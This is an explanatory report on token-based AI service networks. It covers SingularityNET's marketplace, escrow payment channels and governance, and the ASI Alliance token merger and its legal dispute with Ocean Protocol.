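# Token-based networks for sharing AI services, and the claim that they would spread control of advanced AI

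## What a token-based AI network is and what it promises

A token-based AI network is an online network whose participants offer AI work and use a tradable digital token to pay for it and to partly govern the network. The work ranges from translating a sentence to helping train a new model. SingularityNET, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues launched in 2017, was among the earliest. Goertzel told the online magazine Big Think that the platform served two of his goals: a great variety of AI services outside "the proprietary silos of big tech companies", and a powerful and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Other networks, including Bittensor, Gensyn, Sentient and Pluralis, have quite different designs.

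So far the idea has attracted more attention than use. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* for IC3, a university research initiative that takes funding from industry. They concluded that the combination of AI and blockchain technology is still at a very early stage. Mainstream AI developers have made no real use of shared governance, which blockchain communities have practised for years.

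### Narrow AI and general AI

A narrow AI service is a program that does one kind of task and that other people can use over the internet. CardanoCube's *About SingularityNET*, which repeats the project's own description, gives an example of combining two such services. One translates Italian text into English and the other reads text aloud, so running them in sequence turns a page of Italian into English speech.

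Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual tasks at human level or above. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts, teach its staff French and design its next product would plausibly qualify. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that reasoned brilliantly but needed a person to direct every step might meet the first definition but not OpenAI's. Narrow AI was easier to distinguish from general AI in 2017 than it is now, when one chatbot translates, writes code and drafts letters.

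### Blockchains, tokens and votes

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers store and keep in agreement. No single computer can easily alter the record, because its copy would no longer match the others. Allen and colleagues compare a blockchain to a public bulletin board on which people can add messages but never remove them.

The computers that maintain a blockchain all repeat the same calculations, which makes heavy computing on it very expensive. AI models therefore generally run elsewhere, and the blockchain holds payments, votes and short records. A blockchain also preserves whatever people enter, true or false. A record that a certain model produced a certain answer will stay unaltered, but it does not prove that the model was ever run.

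A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves tokens automatically when set conditions are met, much as a vending machine releases a drink after payment without a shopkeeper's approval. For example, it can hold a customer's payment for a translation and release it on delivery. It cannot check the quality of the translation by itself, so a person or another system has to, and much of the engineering in these networks goes into that problem.

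Tokens are tradable digital units that a network uses for payment, reward or voting. They resemble fairground tokens that buy rides, but holders can also resell them at a price that changes from day to day. Some people therefore buy tokens with no interest in using the network's services.

Stake means tokens that a holder locks up in return for influence over the network and a share of its rewards. A larger stake usually brings more influence. Many networks confiscate some of the stake of a participant who cheats, a penalty known as slashing. Holders who do no AI work can often lock up their tokens in support of someone who does, and collect part of the reward.

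A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain, usually with one vote per token. It resembles a housing cooperative that counts votes by share instead of by household, so a neighbour with 60 of the 100 shares outvotes all the others together. Allen and colleagues list the familiar results: wealth gives members power, most holders don't vote, and votes can be bought. Many DAOs also keep a security council, a small group that can overturn a vote that looks fraudulent.

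Designers have tried to reduce the voting power of wealthy token holders. Under quadratic voting, a holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens then has 100 votes and someone with 100 tokens has 10, so an advantage of a hundred to one shrinks to ten to one. But anyone can open more accounts. If the large holder splits the 10,000 tokens evenly among 100 accounts, each account has 10 votes, for a total of 1,000, which restores the hundred-to-one advantage. Preventing this requires proof that each account belongs to a different person, which is hard to reconcile with the privacy that blockchain users expect.

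### The complaint about concentration

The projects start from a complaint that Montes and Goertzel (2019) set out in *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, using SingularityNET as their case. They wrote that an "oligopoly of centralized mega-corporations" dominates AI. Businesses without much capital cannot build the AI they need, while independent developers who could build it for them have neither visibility nor a source of revenue. They added that there are no common standards that would let one developer's program work with another's. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, Goertzel also complained that a few advertising companies were hiring "a disturbing proportion of AI PhDs".

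The complaint is well founded for computing power, which has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, with around a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, roughly 17 times as much as two years earlier, but OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies.

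Customers are concentrated too, with OpenAI alone serving around a billion people. The concentration of data is less clear. Fresh public text is running short, and Allen and colleagues report that some AI developers pay large sums for new material, which favours wealthy developers. But Singh, Lu and colleagues point out in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that much high-quality data sits in hospitals, research laboratories and people's own devices, where the big AI companies cannot simply take it.

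In *Decentralized Technologies for AI Hubs*, Blythman, Arshath and colleagues (2023) examined sites where developers share models, data and code, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. They reported that money flowed from users to the platforms but not back. Contributors had no way to charge for their models, while GitHub sold a coding assistant trained on code its users had uploaded. The researchers worked at Algovera, a start-up in this field, so they had an interest in finding a gap in the market. Some companies do run marketplaces, at least for data, including Amazon. The narrower complaint that small developers have to sell on a large platform's terms is therefore easier to defend than the claim that they have nowhere to sell.

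Hardly anyone openly defends concentrated control of AI. SingularityNET (2019) wrote in its second white paper that the benefits of AI should not go only to a small set of powerful institutions. OpenAI now writes, similarly, that a few institutions must not control most of the capability and most of the upside. People disagree about the remedy, and tokens are only one candidate. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists others, such as data cooperatives and publicly funded supercomputers. More than 1,000 volunteers built the language model BLOOM over a year with French government money, and they didn't need tokens to take part.

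### Four meanings of control

"Control" of AI can mean several things, so a company with a billion users and a token network with no owner can both claim to be spreading it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with "democratisation", which AI companies were using to mean wider use, participation in development, sharing of profits and say in governance. These goals can conflict. Control of AI in token networks can be divided in a similar way into who may use an AI, who earns from it, who sets its rules, and who can change or stop it.

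Use is the easiest of these to spread, and ordinary companies do it routinely. OpenAI's customers can use its models, but that gives them no share of the profits and no power to switch a model off.

Earnings can go to the people who write the software, to those who lend their machines, or to holders who bought the token early and do nothing further. A network that pays thousands of contributors may still send most of its rewards to a few large holders. Taxes could also spread earnings without a token, as could the proposed "Windfall Clause", under which AI firms would bind themselves to give away a meaningful part of any extremely large profits.

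A network's rules cover who may join, what counts as good work, how much that work earns and what the network forbids. In a DAO, the token holders vote on these rules, at least formally.

Who can change or stop an AI depends largely on who holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can retrain the model or turn it off at any time. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy, and no one can recall every copy. In 2023, Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked to the public within about a week.

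People who set the rules of a token network may not be able to change or stop the AI it offers, though in a company those powers mostly go together. A vote can directly alter a program on the blockchain, but the AI model is usually hosted elsewhere, and whoever runs it has to choose to carry out the decision. Allen and colleagues think blockchain communities are far from being able to enforce votes over the training of leading models. In the AI projects they found exploring DAOs to manage networks that run models, the votes covered the network's technical settings and not the models themselves.

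More control of one kind can also mean less of another. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to find new poisons. If the public had a vote, it might well choose to let only a few licensed people use the tool and then share the medicines with everyone. Governance would then be broad even though very few people could use the tool. This report judges each of the projects below on these four points.

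### Layers that can be decentralised

Decentralisation, in the informal definition that Allen and colleagues use, means that no single entity or small cluster of entities has meaningful control over a system. A whole AI system rarely passes or fails that test at once, because it has several layers. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, separate five of them:

- computing, meaning the machines that do the work and the links between them
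- data, the examples from which a model learns
- models, and in particular who owns the weights
- payment, or how the network rewards contributors
- governance, which covers changes to the rules and the settling of disputes

The researchers, some of whom work at the token project FLock.io, count a system as decentralised AI if it meets "some or all" of their criteria. This standard is generous, since a network with one decentralised layer can qualify.

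Federated learning, a method of training a model on data that stays where it is, can decentralise the data layer while leaving governance centralised. Suppose ten hospitals want a model that spots tumours in scans, but may not pool their patients' records. A central server sends the current model to all ten. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and sends back only the resulting changes to the weights. The server averages the changes, updates the model and begins another round. No scan leaves its hospital, but whoever runs the server decides which hospitals take part and when training ends. Kersic and Turkanovic (2024), in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, describe a variant in which a smart contract takes over the server's coordinating role. Someone still has to write the contract, and it matters who can amend it.

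A single company can also control computing that is spread across distant machines. Nvidia, the chip maker, has trained a large language model across two data centres that were far apart, and it directed all the machines. With payment, who runs the market is separate from how prices are set. A single firm can run a market in which buyers and sellers set the prices, and a market with no single operator could still have its prices set centrally.

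A token most directly affects payment, and it may also affect governance through voting. It does not by itself change who owns the chips or who keeps the weights. Power also collects outside these five layers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which argues for training on networks of smaller machines, lists talent and routes to market among the things that shape AI production, along with chips, cloud services and data. A network of borrowed computers could have all the computing power it needs and still have trouble finding researchers or customers.

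### The promise about AGI

Montes and Goertzel argue that narrow AI services that can find, pay and combine with one another would greatly help AI grow into an AGI that benefits humanity. No company or state would own the network, so none would own what it produced. Lifespan Research Institute's *SingularityNET* profile describes the project's mission as creating an AGI that depends on no central entity and is open to anyone. The ASI Alliance, which SingularityNET later formed with other token projects, also wants artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to develop as a public good.

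## SingularityNET: a marketplace where AI services can hire one another

Ben Goertzel and the roboticist David Hanson, whose company makes the humanoid robot Sophia, started SingularityNET in 2017 with several colleagues. In Verdict's *Hanson Robotics*, published that December, Goertzel described a platform on which all the narrow AIs in the world could talk and outsource work to each other. Anyone could contribute without working for a big company or a government agency.

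The founders set out the design in a white paper, a document that explains a blockchain project's plans to prospective token buyers. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating blockchain based network interoperable artificial intelligences*, they promised that the network would offer AI agents "from day one" and relied on its open design and economic incentives to develop it from there. They justified using a blockchain by arguing that smart contracts would let AI programs exchange work and subcontract very flexibly.

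SingularityNET first sold its tokens, then named AGI, in December 2017, raising about $36 million in one minute. Unlock Blockchain reported that 20,000 people had registered and wanted to buy $361 million worth, ten times the amount on offer. The company screened the applicants under identity-check and money-laundering rules and cut their number to 5,000. The marketplace the tokens were for opened fourteen months later. Token holders later got votes in the project, so the sale, which didn't require buyers to build or use AI, also helped decide who would have a say.

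A beta version of the marketplace went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 28 February 2019. The Sociable likened it to an app store for AI services, aimed at companies and developers. According to The Sociable, the project's view was that decentralised control was not yet crucial but would become so as AI grew more powerful.

In a second white paper, published the same month, SingularityNET listed services under development for social robots, including face recognition, gaze tracking, laughter detection and separating several people's voices. The team also planned to give the robot Sophia a working model of the thoughts and feelings of the person in front of it. Such a robot is a plausible customer for this kind of marketplace because one conversation requires many narrow skills, and few developers are good at all of them.

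### One purchase, step by step

A seller first publishes an entry in the registry, a smart contract that lists organisations and the AI services they offer. Buyers can search it by organisation, service name or tag, according to SingularityNET's code repository. Longer service descriptions are stored outside the blockchain on IPFS, a file-sharing network.

The service can be an ordinary program that contains no blockchain code and handles no payments. The seller runs it alongside a daemon, a program that works in the background. SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* (2019) describes how buyers send their requests to the daemon, which checks them and passes the valid ones to the service.

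A smart contract called the Multi-Party Escrow holds the buyer's money. This program replaces the trusted third party, such as a solicitor, who would normally hold money in escrow until the seller is entitled to it. Every payment on Ethereum takes time and costs a fee, so paying separately for each call would make cheap services impractical. SingularityNET's documentation, *MultiPartyEscrow contract*, describes a payment channel that avoids this problem. The buyer sets money aside for one seller and sends that seller signed promises of payment directly, and neither uses the blockchain again until the seller wants to collect.

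Suppose a translation service charges 0.5 tokens per call. The buyer deposits 100 tokens in the escrow contract and opens a channel that names the seller, the amount and an expiry date. With the first call, the buyer sends a digitally signed note that entitles the seller to 0.5 tokens. Each later note is for the total owed so far and replaces the one before, so the second is for 1 token and the thirtieth is for 15.

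| Event | Total on the latest note | Seller has collected | Left in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer opens the channel | none | 0 | 100 |
| Call 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Call 2 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Call 30 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| Seller claims | none | 15 | 85 |
| Call 31 | 0.5 | 15 | 85 |

At every call, the daemon checks that the signature is genuine, the total is right and the deposit covers it. To collect, the seller submits the latest note to the escrow contract, which pays out 15 tokens. The other 85 can go back to the buyer or stay in the channel for further calls. The 30 calls therefore require no blockchain transactions beyond the deposit, the opening of the channel and the claim.

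If the channel stays open, the seller could try to submit the 15-token note again. To prevent this, each channel has a counter, and every note includes the counter's current value. A claim raises the counter by one, which invalidates all old notes and resets the running total to zero. Neither side has to wait for the blockchain to confirm a claim before the next call, which matters when Ethereum is slow.

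Both sides face small risks. A seller who takes a note and returns a useless result gains 0.5 tokens, and the buyer can then stop paying. A seller who disappears can't take the rest of the deposit, but the buyer must wait until the expiry date to recover it. If the seller doesn't claim payment before that date, the buyer can take back all 100 tokens, including the 15 the seller has earned.

The buyer gets translations, while the translation model's weights stay with the seller, who can retrain the model, raise the price or withdraw the service. SingularityNET could remove a service from its website, but it cannot switch off a program on someone else's machine. The network does spread control in that no single operator hosts all the models, although each model still has one owner.

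Some parts of the system are still centralized. A small team at the SingularityNET Foundation maintains the marketplace website, which uses a central copy of the registry instead of searching the blockchain at each visit. Buyers with the technical skill can query the registry contract directly, but everyone else sees only the services that the website displays.

### What hiring takes besides payment

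With these tools, one service can already hire another. Suppose a seller offers to turn a page of Italian into English speech for 2 tokens. The seller's program translates the page, then pays someone else's speech service 0.5 tokens to read the English aloud. The customer pays the seller through one payment channel and the seller pays the speech service through another, so the customer doesn't need to know that the speech service exists.

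The escrow contract lets a buyer give a channel its own signing key, separate from the key to the buyer's wallet. The translation program can hold this signing key and pay for speech on its own, and the most it can waste is the deposit in that channel. The two channels are not linked, so if the speech comes out garbled, the translator has still spent 0.5 tokens and has a dissatisfied customer.

In this example a programmer picked the speech service and wrote the code that calls it. The founders wanted programs to find and hire each other without a programmer doing this work, which requires a description of each service that other programs can interpret.

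The daemon supplies part of this. SingularityNET built it around gRPC, a common standard for programs to call one another over a network. Under gRPC, each service declares the format of its messages. From that declaration, another program can determine that the speech service takes text and returns sound, but not that the text has to be in English. A program that sent Italian text would receive a correctly formatted but nonsensical recording, and would still be charged for it.

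AI-DSL, a planned language for describing AI services, is meant to fill this gap. DSL stands for "domain-specific language", a language designed for one kind of job. SingularityNET's *Our Vision* links it to a self-organising network of AI agents that outsource work to each other. With good enough descriptions, a program that needed to turn Italian text into English speech could assemble the chain itself by matching each service's output to the next one's input.

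Descriptions of this kind work best for properties that are either true or false, such as the language of a text, and less well for quality. A seller could use a formal language to describe a translator as accurate on medical documents whether or not it was, so somebody would still have to test the claim.

A program also needs a way to choose among sellers. A search for the tag "translation" might bring up ten services, and ratings could help to rank them. The blockchain project directory Built on Cardano describes a system in which customers rate services, and a developer whose ratings fall too low loses voting rights. A seller can cheat such a system by opening a second account, buying from itself and leaving a glowing review. The tokens return to the seller, so this costs little more than the transaction fees.

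SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, a long inventory of the organisation that members of its elected Supervisory Council wrote with several colleagues in 2024, gives the clearest picture of how much had been built. The registry, the daemon, the escrow contract and the marketplace all worked, though the marketplace was still in beta. The foundation's three major platforms under development were the marketplace, a blockchain called HyperCycle, and Hyperon, a framework for building AGI. AI-DSL was not on that list. The reputation scores then in use mostly measured how much time people spent on community activities, so they would not help a program choose a good translation service. Programs could therefore pay one another, but automatic hiring was still largely a plan.

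### How much use the marketplace has had

There are no reliable public figures for the number of services on the marketplace, the calls they receive or the money they earn. The payment channels make calls harder to count because the blockchain records a seller's claim of 15 tokens, for example, but not the 30 calls behind it. Free calls leave no payment record at all, and SoftwareOne, a reseller that lists the marketplace, notes that most services offer a limited number of them. Adding up all the claims would give an estimate of total revenue, but it would include any purchases sellers made from themselves.

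In the absence of figures, the council's findings are the best evidence. Five years after the launch, the council judged that the marketplace had not kept up with the market, was difficult to use and had no formal help process. A technical assessment found almost no community support for it. Even the volunteers who promoted SingularityNET had shown no interest in promoting the marketplace.

Even among developers who received SingularityNET's own grants, many used none of the project's tools, and some never listed their work on the marketplace. Grant recipients usually took their projects elsewhere after delivering what they had promised. Developers without grants presumably saw even less reason to sell through the network.

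An anonymous reviewer at CoinClear also described use as "low by any measure", which is weak evidence alone but agrees with the council's account. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, had published a forecast of exciting commercial uses by the end of 2020. The council's account shows no sign that they had arrived by 2024.

The council blamed poor design and a shortage of developers. General chatbots have probably reduced demand for the marketplace as well. In 2019, a customer who wanted a document translated, summarised and rewritten might have needed three services. One chatbot can now do all three, so customers have less reason to combine narrow programs and pay for them with a token whose price fluctuates.

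Developers were still updating SingularityNET's daemon on 1 March 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 52 people had bookmarked it, which is few for a program meant to connect the world's AI services. QuickNode, which sells blockchain infrastructure, now lists FET as the marketplace's payment token. FET is the token of the alliance that SingularityNET joined through a token merger in 2024.

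### Who governs it

The project planned to become a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative", with a foundation to get it started. The second white paper included a timetable for handing power to token holders, with one vote per token. They would vote on minor changes in the first two years and on major ones in the third and fourth, with 51% enough to pass. From the fifth year, a major change would need 65%.

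On paper the foundation kept to much of this. It put several large decisions to token holders and required 65% for approval. But according to SingularityNET's *Blueprint*, only the foundation could call a vote, and it decided which wallets qualified and how to count them. Token holders could vote yes or no on a finished proposal, but could not amend it or put forward their own. Before the 2024 vote on the token merger, the foundation negotiated in private and scheduled the new body's constitution for release after the result. The council distinguished "community input" from "community rights."

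Money was even more centralised. The foundation proposed how to divide newly created tokens, and holders approved the plan in a non-binding vote. The foundation received 50%, and 30% went to Deep Funding, its grants programme. Another 18.5% went to purposes such as trading liquidity and rewards for holders. The remaining 1.5% went to the Supervisory Council, which passed a third of its share to the Ambassador Program, a group that recruits for and promotes the project.

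The groups were less independent than these percentages suggest. The foundation held the keys to all the wallets and could stop many payments at once. The council estimated that the foundation could cut off almost any group's funding within three months. The groups also could not vote with the tokens set aside for them.

The council had little power. Fewer than 100 voters elected its three members. The foundation ran the ballot and gave more weight to voters who held more tokens. The winners could not tell how the foundation had calculated the result, and at their first meeting they realised that they "had no idea why the voters had voted for us". Their job was to write non-binding proposals for decentralisation. During their seven-month term they publicly opposed the foundation over the merger, and afterwards they wondered how this would affect their chances of getting future posts.

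Deep Funding came closer to shared control. When it opened in March 2022, the organisers promised in TechBullion that token holders would "ultimately decide" which projects got money. By 2024 token holders were choosing projects through a form of quadratic voting, with each vote also adjusted by the voter's reputation score. The foundation still set the total budget, signed the contracts, and either wrote many of the calls for proposals or chose who would write them.

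Only about 100 wallets voted, and the council thought the competing teams were most likely voting among themselves. The reputation score could make this worse, because people raised their score by spending more time on the platform and could then use the added weight to support their own proposals. An engineer's influence would also depend more on free time than on skill.

Knowles (2025), in *SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants*, reported that one set of grants gave more than $1 million to 16 projects, an average of a little over $60,000 each, with recipients in nine countries, including Argentina and Sweden. According to the ASI Alliance, recipients keep full ownership of their intellectual property, so the programme spreads income among developers but doesn't make token holders joint owners of the results. In March 2026 the programme became part of DEEP Projects, which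 describes itself as the new home of SingularityNET's innovation fund.

The Ambassador Program used the most equal voting system in the organisation. Anyone could join, with or without tokens. After 12 hours of participation and 6 hours of completed tasks, a member could claim a role that carried one vote. But members decided how to spend only 0.5% of the newly created tokens, and their votes gave them no rights within the foundation.

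There are decent arguments for letting a few people control the money and the core software. The council itself thought central development of the software was appropriate at this stage. It also acknowledged that members of a DAO can vote to split the treasury among themselves instead of funding any work. If a wallet needs several signatures, payments stall whenever a signatory is away. People who are paid in tokens mostly sell them immediately, which lowers the value of everyone else's tokens.

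Outsiders had little say over the project's direction, and none of these reasons explains why. The foundation's leaders, above all Goertzel, set strategy in what the council called a "fully centralized manner". The council found this understandable, since funders had joined because they believed in Goertzel's vision of AGI. It was more troubled that nobody outside the foundation could stop a project on ethical grounds. The foundation was working on a risk management framework, but it had no practical influence yet, and marketplace services did not have to pass any safety review. The council complained that funding for development kept growing while "almost nothing" went to ethics and safety.

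### Hyperon and the change of direction

Much of the project's ambition now depends on Hyperon, a system that Goertzel and his colleagues rebuilt from the earlier OpenCog. Its central component, the Atomspace, stores knowledge as items and the links between them. Programs written in a purpose-built language, MeTTa, search and rewrite this store. In a household robot, for example, a neural network might recognise a cup at the edge of a table and add that fact to the store. A logic program could combine it with the rule that cups break when they fall, and a planning program could then have the robot move the cup.

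SingularityNET and its partners released Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1 in Lisbon on 13 November 2025, along with an early developer version of a new blockchain, ASI:Chain. According to the ASI Alliance, Hyperon is meant to do the reasoning and ASI:Chain to connect systems. IT Brief UK reported that the release included improved versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, and that MeTTa would also be the main language for smart contracts on the new chain.

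This is quite a different idea of cooperation from the 2019 marketplace, where the translation program sends text to the speech program and gets a recording back, and neither has access to the other's workings. In DefiLlama's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said systems built with Hyperon can "share intermediate cognitive state, not just pass API calls around". (An API call is a request from one program to another.) A shared store would remove some of the need for a language like AI-DSL, since every program would already represent knowledge in the same way. However, developers have to write or adapt their programs for it, whereas the daemon accepts almost any existing service.

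The blockchain would also do more. The escrow contract uses Ethereum only to hold and move money, but Goertzel wants ASI:Chain to handle memory, computing and reasoning as well. This is a demanding goal because heavy computing on a blockchain is expensive. He proposes processing many operations in parallel and dividing the chain into sections, each with its own way of reaching agreement. He expects the earliest use to come from sections that sell computing and memory for stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Stablecoins would spare customers the price swings of the project's own token, but they would also weaken the case for paying in that token.

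Goertzel said that the new release turns AGI architecture "into something you can actually deploy", although it is still labelled alpha. When he gave the interview, ASI:Chain had not yet reached its public test network, so his account of how it will handle billions of interactions describes a design goal rather than measured performance.

Hyperon's code is open, so anyone with the skill can run a copy and change it. The marketplace spreads this kind of control less widely, because sellers there normally keep their models private. But decisions about Hyperon's main version are less widely shared. The foundation employs the core developers, and in 2024 the council reported that the organisation's other groups had "no input whatsoever" on the developers' work.

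## The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance: a merger of tokens and a member's exit

In March 2024 SingularityNET and two other token projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, proposed to replace their three tokens with one. They called their partnership the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, or ASI Alliance. Ocean left in October 2025, and Fetch.ai has since accused it of selling tokens promised to its community. Ocean denies the allegations.

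### What each project brought

SingularityNET contributed its marketplace and its AGI research. Fetch.ai contributed a blockchain and software agents, which are programs that find, message and pay other programs on their owners' behalf. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. For example, a restaurant registers its booking agent in the Almanac, a public directory that lists each agent's address and the kinds of message it can process. A diner's agent searches the directory, requests a table for four and pays the deposit. If the restaurant's agent is offline, a mailbox holds the request until the agent reconnects.

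Ocean Protocol contributed a market for data. A supermarket chain, for example, might let a researcher analyse its sales records but not copy them. On Ocean, the chain can sell a datatoken, which gives the buyer a right to use one dataset, in this case by running an approved algorithm on it. The algorithm runs where the records are stored, and the researcher receives only the results. Coin Bureau's *Ocean Protocol Review 2026* (2026) warns that the results can still reveal private details if the chain sets its permissions carelessly.

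Customers paid with FET on Fetch.ai, AGIX on SingularityNET and OCEAN on Ocean. With a shared token, a developer could buy access to data, have an AI service process it and sell the result through an agent without holding three currencies. The law firm Mayer Brown described this aim in *Three-Body Problem* (2024), its analysis of the proposal.

The founders also hoped to compete with the largest AI companies. In Fetch.ai's *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), Goertzel said the merger "strengthens our ability to challenge Big Tech's bid for control over AI". The announcement predicted faster investment in AGI and a total token value of $7.5 billion. That figure was the combined market value of the three existing tokens, including units not yet released, rather than new money for chips or researchers.

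### The votes and the exchange

Fetch.ai's token holders voted three times, once on merging their token and once on each partner. Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024), a public record of the first ballot, shows a turnout of 44.81%, just above the required 40%, with 99.81% in favour. Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) shows a turnout of 43.79% in the second ballot, on SingularityNET, with 99.55% in favour. With so little opposition, the only real difficulty was reaching the required turnout. The figures imply that about 552 million tokens were eligible each time.

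SingularityNET's holders also approved the merger, but Ocean joined without holding any vote of its token holders.

The projects fixed the exchange rates in advance:

| Old token | FET received for 1 token | FET received for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AGIX | 0.433350 | 4,333.50 |
| OCEAN | 0.433226 | 4,332.26 |

Tsentsura (2025) reports in *What Caused the Fetch.ai-Ocean Protocol Dispute?* that the exchange rates reflected market values on 25 March 2024. Someone who exchanged 10,000 OCEAN therefore received fewer tokens, but each was worth about 2.3 times as much as an OCEAN token at those prices.

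The alliance used FET as its common token instead of the new token, ASI, that the founders had planned. It rebranded FET without creating a new smart contract, so most exchanges still list the token as FET. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* describes the conversion as voluntary, with the old tokens remaining valid, although Mayer Brown had expected it to be mandatory. By October 2025, holders had exchanged about 81% of all OCEAN.

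### One token, three treasuries

Each project kept its own legal entity, leaders, staff and treasury, and none had a fixed obligation to work on joint products. Mayer Brown compared the arrangement to a joint venture. It also resembled a currency union, in which each country keeps its own government and budget but can lower the value of the shared currency.

A new foundation in Singapore was to coordinate the alliance under a council of four. The founders proposed Fetch.ai's Humayun Sheikh as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Ocean's Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy as the other members. This gave Ocean, whose token holders had not voted on the merger, half the seats.

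Admitting a new project, creating more tokens or amending the constitution required two-thirds of the council and a majority of the token holders' votes. The council had four members, so three had to agree, and Ocean's two members could block any of these changes. Each of the three foundations then had to ratify the decision. On other matters, the council chose whether to ask token holders to vote.

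Council members had no fiduciary duty to token holders, meaning no legal obligation to put the holders' interests first. Mayer Brown also pointed out that each foundation had to ratify major decisions, but nobody had explained how it would identify its own voters once their separate token had disappeared.

### Ocean leaves

On 9 October 2025, Ocean's foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the alliance with immediate effect. The Block reported that Ocean wanted independent funding and control over its own token. Ocean planned to spend part of the profits from spin-off businesses on buying and destroying OCEAN tokens, which would reduce the supply.

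Ocean reportedly had complaints about its partners too. *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026) quotes it as calling the alliance's governance "administratively heavy, slow, and prioritizing show over practical product development". The article appears to be machine-written, so it deserves some caution. By this account, Fetch.ai had also pressed Ocean to convert its whole treasury into FET, and Ocean refused because it considered the treasury the property of an independent body. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute Ocean's version.

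The alliance first responded that "transitions are natural". Its directors then gave their preliminary view, in *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, that Ocean was in apparent breach of its contract with the other two founders. They also suspended the bridge, which people used to exchange OCEAN for FET.

### The dispute over the community's tokens

The sides largely agree about the early events. The ASI Alliance's open letter *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, which draws on Ocean's own posts, traces the dispute to 719.1 million OCEAN tokens that Ocean created in 2023. These tokens, 51% of the supply, went into a wallet for "community incentives". The three founders wrote in the alliance's April 2024 vision paper that about 700 million such tokens would still fund incentive programmes after the merger.

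In June 2025 oceanDAO, the group that held the tokens, transferred its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new Cayman Islands entity whose only director was Bruce Pon. On 1 July about 661 million OCEAN from the community wallet was converted into 286 million FET. Based on Coin Bureau's supply figures, this conversion probably accounted for more than half of all OCEAN ever converted.

The fate of the 286 million FET is less certain. Bubblemaps (2025), a firm that traces blockchain payments, stated on its case page that Ocean sold more than $100 million worth. But according to Tsentsura, Bubblemaps's underlying analysis traced about 270 million FET to exchanges and trading firms, and the firm could not confirm a sale, though it noted that such transfers usually precede one. Once tokens reach an exchange, the blockchain no longer shows individual trades. The alliance's letter cites a post in which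 Ocean said Ocean Expeditions had raised about $22.4 million for the community. The public figures do not explain the gap between that sum and $100 million.

Sheikh wrote that, in his personal opinion, if Ocean had done this as a stand-alone project, it would count as a "rug pull", crypto slang for promoters running off with investors' money. According to BeInCrypto, Ocean's foundation called his statements "false, misleading, and libelous". The foundation argued that neither oceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions had signed the merger agreement, so neither owed the alliance anything. It also claimed that Fetch.ai still had to put 110.9 million FET into the bridge.

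For a few days a settlement looked possible. On 24 October Sheikh offered to drop every legal claim if Ocean returned the tokens, and a company acting as mediator said Ocean was willing to consider a written proposal. The news outlet Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return about $120 million. Three days later Ocean insisted that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions.

On 4 November Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a class action in a federal court in New York. The complaint, as summarised in CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, accuses Ocean, its founders, oceanDAO and Ocean Expeditions of fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract, among other things. The plaintiffs allege that the defendants sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the tokens then in circulation, and that a small group controlled a treasury that Ocean had presented as autonomous.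 Ocean's lawyer, Preston Byrne, called the case "a very strange lawsuit" that seemed designed for social media. Goertzel said he was unpleasantly surprised by Ocean's conduct but would leave the legal questions to lawyers.

The vision paper is the strongest public evidence for Fetch.ai's side, because Ocean agreed to that description of the tokens. Ocean has a serious legal answer, since a promise by one organisation does not automatically bind another that never signed it. But Pon co-founded Ocean and became sole director of the entity that received the treasury, so the two organisations' independence is open to question.

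The New York court may never decide these questions. The founders and an associated organisation argued in February 2026 that it had no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over a decentralised organisation, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025). Law360's case page showed no ruling as of May 2026, and no court is known to have decided since then whether the conversion or the alleged sales were unlawful.

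### What token holders could do about it

FET holders had voted to let Ocean in, but they had no vote on its departure or on what Ocean Expeditions did with its tokens. They could see large transfers on the blockchain only after the fact, and they could not see who had approved them. An ordinary holder had little hope of finding out alone. Sheikh, the alliance's chairman, offered a $250,000 reward for the identities of oceanDAO's signatories.

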